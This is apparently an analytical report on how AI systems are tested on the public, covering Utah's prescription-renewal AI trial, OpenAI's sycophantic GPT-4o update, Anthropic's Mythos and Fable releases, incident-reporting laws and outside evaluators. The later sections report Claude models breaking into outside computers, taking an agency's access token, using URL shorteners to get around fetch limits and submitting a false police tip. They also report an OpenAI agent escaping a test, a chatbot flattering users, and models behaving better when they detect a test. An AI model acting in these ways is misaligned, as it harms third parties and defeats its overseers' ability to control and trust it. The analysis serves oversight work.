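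The benefits remain unproven. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. But his figure includes people who can't afford their drugs, and a chatbot won't help with that. The state planned to measure most benefits only in later phases, and Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch.

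### New trials with outside evaluators

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more trials in October 2026, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and drugs without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and other topical drugs, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy after childbirth. The Nolla Health and Expect Fitness trials go further than Doctronic's because the software assesses a new complaint instead of continuing a treatment that a doctor chose. Their low stakes partly offset the added risk, since a mistake about acne is rarely dangerous.

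The state has also changed how it vets proposals. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that Utah introduced outside evaluators along with the new trials. These state-approved evaluators will examine each new proposal's clinical and technical claims. A working group from the medical board meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before approval, so the board should no longer learn about a trial from the news. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the program, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

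### The draft law

On November 24 the AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems make suggestions, and a clinician decides. Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the case, but follow an approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

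Several clauses closely match problems that came up in the Doctronic trial, although the resemblance alone can't prove where they came from.

| Clause in the draft | Counterpart in the trial |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of cases is not meaningful review | Phase 3 |
| Checking after the output reaches the patient is not meaningful review | Phase 2 |
| A reviewer with too little information cannot give meaningful review | The dispute over health records |
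| AI that acts before review needs a temporary agreement with the state | The trial's own legal basis |
| No such agreement may waive malpractice liability | Doctronic's terms of service |
| Whoever controls such a system can be sued as a health care provider | The same terms, which denied a doctor-patient relationship |

Other parts don't obviously come from the trial. Hospitals would have to document every AI tool they run, including its version, the patients it is used on and who is told about its failures. They could not require clinicians to use AI as a condition of employment. A clinician who followed a faulty AI recommendation would be presumed to have acted properly if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error.

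Lawmakers seem to have learned more from the trial about supervision and responsibility than about medical risk. The five-month results came entirely from phase 1, so they contain no evidence about renewals issued without a doctor checking them first. The draft's caution about such systems is reasonable given how little anyone knows, but the trial hasn't shown that they are dangerous.

The draft would also let systems act before a clinician's review only under a temporary agreement, which the state's current rules limit to 12 months with up to two one-year extensions. A company could pass every phase and then have to go back to having a doctor review each renewal first, unless lawmakers lifted the limit or created a permanent license. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have already introduced bills to license AI medical services.

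## How frontier AI models are tested on the public

Doctronic had to sign a contract with Utah before its software could renew a prescription for blood pressure pills. In April 2025, OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to change how its chatbot, ChatGPT, answered 500 million people a week, some of whom were asking about their health or about suicide.

ChatGPT runs on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A robotaxi has one task, and its maker can list the streets where it will drive. People use a frontier model to write software, settle arguments and decide whether to quit a job. No company can test all of these uses in advance, so releasing the model is also a live test.

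### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches what people do with them and applies the lessons to the next one. It tried an early version of this in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a release that went wrong, restated the argument. It said that the company's evaluations "won't catch everything" and that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users." But it limited this to subtle or emerging problems, such as a change in tone. The company said it tests extensively before launch for severe dangers it already knows about, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

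This argument is similar to the case for testing cars on real roads. It holds only if each release is a small enough step that people can tolerate its failures, and if the company notices those failures before the next release.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model with goals so different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, so nobody needed a live test to learn that it was a fault.

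In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained how its own pre-release tests had led to break-ins on real organizations' computers. It wrote that companies test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", PBS reported.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and everyone had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

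OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update had already gone through several kinds of checks.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared questions | Generally good |
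| Safety evaluations | Focused mostly on malicious users, with no specific test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial was the nearest equivalent of a small road test, and its results were misleading. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The user trial also counted these clicks, so OpenAI had partly trained the model to please people and then tested whether it pleased them. A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI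 more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Exposing a model to more users helps to find rare faults, but this one seems to have been common. If one conversation in 20 contained obvious flattery, someone who checked 60 of them for it would have had a 95% chance of finding an example. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of its launch checks. Expert testers had warned its managers, who chose to rely on the favorable numbers instead. The company later called this "the wrong call".

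OpenAI learned from live use that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. It might not have learned this otherwise. The company said it would now give that use much more weight in its safety work.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases. Testing on volunteers would be fairer than the April release, which OpenAI expected to be a subtle change and did not announce in advance. Users then had little reason to suspect that a different model was advising them.

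Outsiders learned a good deal from this episode, mainly because OpenAI explained it within a week of the rollback. With that explanation, any developer that trains on users' ratings could check its own models for the same effect. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also said he had extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two. But OpenAI investigated itself and published no count of harmful conversations, so nobody outside the company can say how much damage the update did.

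### Restricting Mythos, then releasing Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because it said the model was too good at breaking into software to release widely in a secure way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Selected organizations got a version called Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The plan gave defenders a head start on attackers, who could expect to have similar tools soon.

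Some outsiders suspected that Mythos's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organization Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports some caution about the model, though it doesn't show how much the defenders gained from early access.

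Anthropic also monitored the model's behavior. According to the company's figures, as summarized by hugobowne in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model got around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. A rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100,000 evasions in a billion responses. In one set of staged coding tests, the model took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Staged tests can pack many dangerous situations into a few runs, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often such actions happen in ordinary work. Anthropic urged Glasswing participants to monitor the model.

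A company can use a restricted release to learn what its model can do for careful experts, but it learns little about whether criminals can get around the safeguards. It has kept criminals out, and the users it has let in, such as a bank's security team, have no reason to spend a week disguising an attack as a homework question.

On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. When users asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system sent their questions to a less capable model, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The public could therefore use the stronger model for most purposes, but people with good reasons to ask about those subjects, including some of the defenders Glasswing was meant to help, got answers from the less capable one.

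Anthropic had planned a different safeguard for people using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI. It would have secretly weakened the model for them, but Anthropic dropped the plan after protests. The secrecy would have been bad for safety research, because an outside evaluator could have unknowingly tested the weakened model and published the results as those of the full-strength model. When a system openly routes a question to a weaker model, the evaluator at least knows which model answered.

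### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

A model can affect the public before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped onto the internet during a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over five days the agent broke into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently looking for the test's answers.

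Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models on July 30 and a fourth on September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic discovered a stranger case after it disclosed the fourth break-in. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the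 instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a suspect. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the tip.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic's own report gives October 8. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic's safeguards played no part in keeping it from them. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent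 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The tip became public on October 9 in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with three other kinds of behavior:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In one case, Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it found a way into the university's server.
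- Claude reached data that required a fee or an access token, which works like a password. Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.
- Claude used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on what it could fetch.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since nothing was blocking Claude. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the police would have received the same false statement whatever Claude intended.

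Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. When it tested its new tools on the cases in the report, they blocked every one. This check was necessary but weak, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Waymo's June software update also responded to known lane closures, but its cars drove into other closures in the autumn.

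In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the summer break-ins on poor operational security and on the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already added a system in August that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. When the system detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The system is most like an attentive safety driver in a test car, a safeguard Anthropic lacked on July 18.

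### What the law makes companies report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. None of these laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
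| Reporting duty applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |

What the laws cover matters more than their deadlines. California's law covers loss of control over a model, or theft of one, if either kills or injures someone. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's amended law largely follows California's.

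The false tip would almost certainly not qualify under either state's law, because nobody was hurt. The break-ins probably would not either. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to hide them, so the clause on deception would not apply. The flattering update might have qualified, but only if someone traced an injury to it and showed that it amounted to a loss of control, which would be hard to argue.

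The European definition is somewhat broader, since it includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The summer break-ins might well count as such breaches, if the code covers tests of that kind.

The public will see little of what companies report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. Another provision could be more useful to officials because it lets them learn about some dangers before a model is released. Large developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

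Nearly everything the public knows about these episodes therefore comes from companies that chose to publish it, or from users who noticed something wrong. American carmakers likewise don't have to report when a driverless car breaks the law without hitting anything, but they must report a crash if an airbag goes off, even if no one is hurt. The frontier laws don't require reports of any comparably minor, easily recognized event. Unauthorized access to somebody else's computer would be a good trigger for a report because it is easy to define, it doesn't depend on injury, and the victims have an obvious interest in finding out.

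### Evaluators inside the companies

Reporting laws also depend on the company noticing the incident. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, but missed some from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The break-in had happened in January, seven months earlier.

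Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. Using a model is reasonable because people could not read nine million transcripts, but a reviewer from the same model family may share the blind spots of the model it reviews. An outside evaluator could check for this by reading a random sample.

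In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It compared these staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

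These arrangements address the main weakness of the companies' own reports: outsiders have to trust the company's choice of what to look for. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said the October disclosures showed the need for credible third-party verification, though his organization has a stake in the idea because it now does such work at OpenAI. But METR is inside Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can penalize the bank.

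Rights to publish will matter most when a finding is embarrassing. The details a rival needs to fix the same fault may also be trade secrets or help an attacker, so even a justified redaction can remove them. One remedy would be to let evaluators at different companies share unredacted findings under a duty of confidence.

Anthropic has also let outside partners study live use through a tool called Anthropic Insights. The partners proposed research questions, and the company helped adapt them to the tool. The partners tested their setups on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before any Claude users' data was involved. Anthropic checked the proposals for legal risk but says it did not steer them based on whether the findings would make it look good. This gives outsiders evidence about ordinary use, which incident reports leave out, but only on subjects the company agrees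 to let them study.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Researchers can judge Waymo's safety by dividing its crashes by the miles it drives. Frontier AI has no agreed unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can greatly change the result, as Anthropic's figures for the break-ins show.

| What counts as exposure | Transcripts | Break-ins found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
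| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Everything in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models behaved the same way in all three rows. In most of the 481 million runs, Claude had little chance to break into anything, just as a car on an empty road has little chance to hit anyone. A fair rate would count only the occasions when the model could have done the harm. For the false tip, those might be visits to pages with a form that somebody would read.

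Regulators also cannot limit a model to certain settings, the way California could bar Waymo from freeways but allow it on city streets. OpenAI could not similarly withdraw the flattering GPT-4o from people in distress while leaving it with programmers, because the same person may be both within an hour. Fable 5's rerouting by subject comes closest to restricting a car's operating conditions. But software has to guess from a person's words whether a chemistry question is dangerous, whereas it can tell from a car's position whether the car is on a freeway.

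Users also change the test conditions. OpenAI's users used a general assistant as a personal counselor without asking the company, whereas a robotaxi passenger cannot take the car somewhere its maker has excluded.

One flaw is present in every copy of a model at once. Cars that share software have the same problem, as the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan showed, but the scale is different. Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 cars, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated it. Central control also makes repairs faster. OpenAI restored the old model for everyone in about a day, and Waymo took two weeks to update its fleet. (A company that lets people download a model has no such remedy, because it cannot take the copies back.)

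This makes a slow rollout more valuable for a chatbot than for a car. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its users for a week and had people check samples of the conversations for flattery, it would have had ample data while exposing five million people instead of 500 million.

A frontier company can collect data very quickly. Suppose each of those 500 million people has ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a billion leads to some terrible harm. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, the company would need about three billion conversations for a 95% chance that the harm occurs at least once, and it would reach that number in just over four days. Waymo took years to drive enough miles for a meaningful count of serious injuries.

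Live testing on this scale makes rare harms happen quickly but doesn't necessarily reveal them. A car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, but if someone stops taking a medicine because a chatbot praised the idea, the company sees only a pleasant conversation that ended with a thumbs-up.

Restoring an old model does not undo what people did on the new one's advice. Road deaths are irreversible too, but a single car can kill only a limited number of people. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon might do so in one conversation, and no later update would undo that. The case for learning from live use fails for harms like that, because the first incident could do too much harm. OpenAI accepts this distinction in its account of what it tests before launch.

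### Models that recognize a test

Frontier models may behave differently when they detect a test, unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. This makes laboratory tests weaker evidence of how the models will behave in public use.

In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. By October 2025, the company had stopped relying on some of its own test results for this reason. They came from staged scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that submitted the false murder tip nine months later, to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognized them when it didn't say so. The company declined to publish the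 full results because it did not trust them to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A small model of the problem shows how misleading such a test could be. Let a be the rate of misbehavior when a model treats a situation as a test, b the rate when it treats the situation as real, and p the share of situations that it takes for tests. Then

measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest. If it classifies 90% of laboratory runs as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.9%. If it classifies only 5% of real tasks as tests, the rate in live use will be about 9.6%, about five times as high. Running more laboratory tests would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in live use.

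A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the summer break-ins, Claude had been told that real computers were part of a simulation, which may have made it more willing to attack them. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so the false belief explains only part of what happened. Anthropic published the transcript for others to study, and a rival could try the same edits on its own models.

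Live evidence is more valuable when laboratory results are this hard to trust, but it helps only if someone reviews it. The false tip, for example, went unread for 72 days. Companies could get much of the benefit from tasks their own staff give models at work, as long as monitors can stop a harmful action before it reaches anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's decision to disconnect its evaluations from the internet protects the public, but it could help models recognize that they are being tested. Recorded copies of real websites might reduce that problem if they responded well enough for a model to treat them as real. For example, a model could fill in a police form that no police department would receive.
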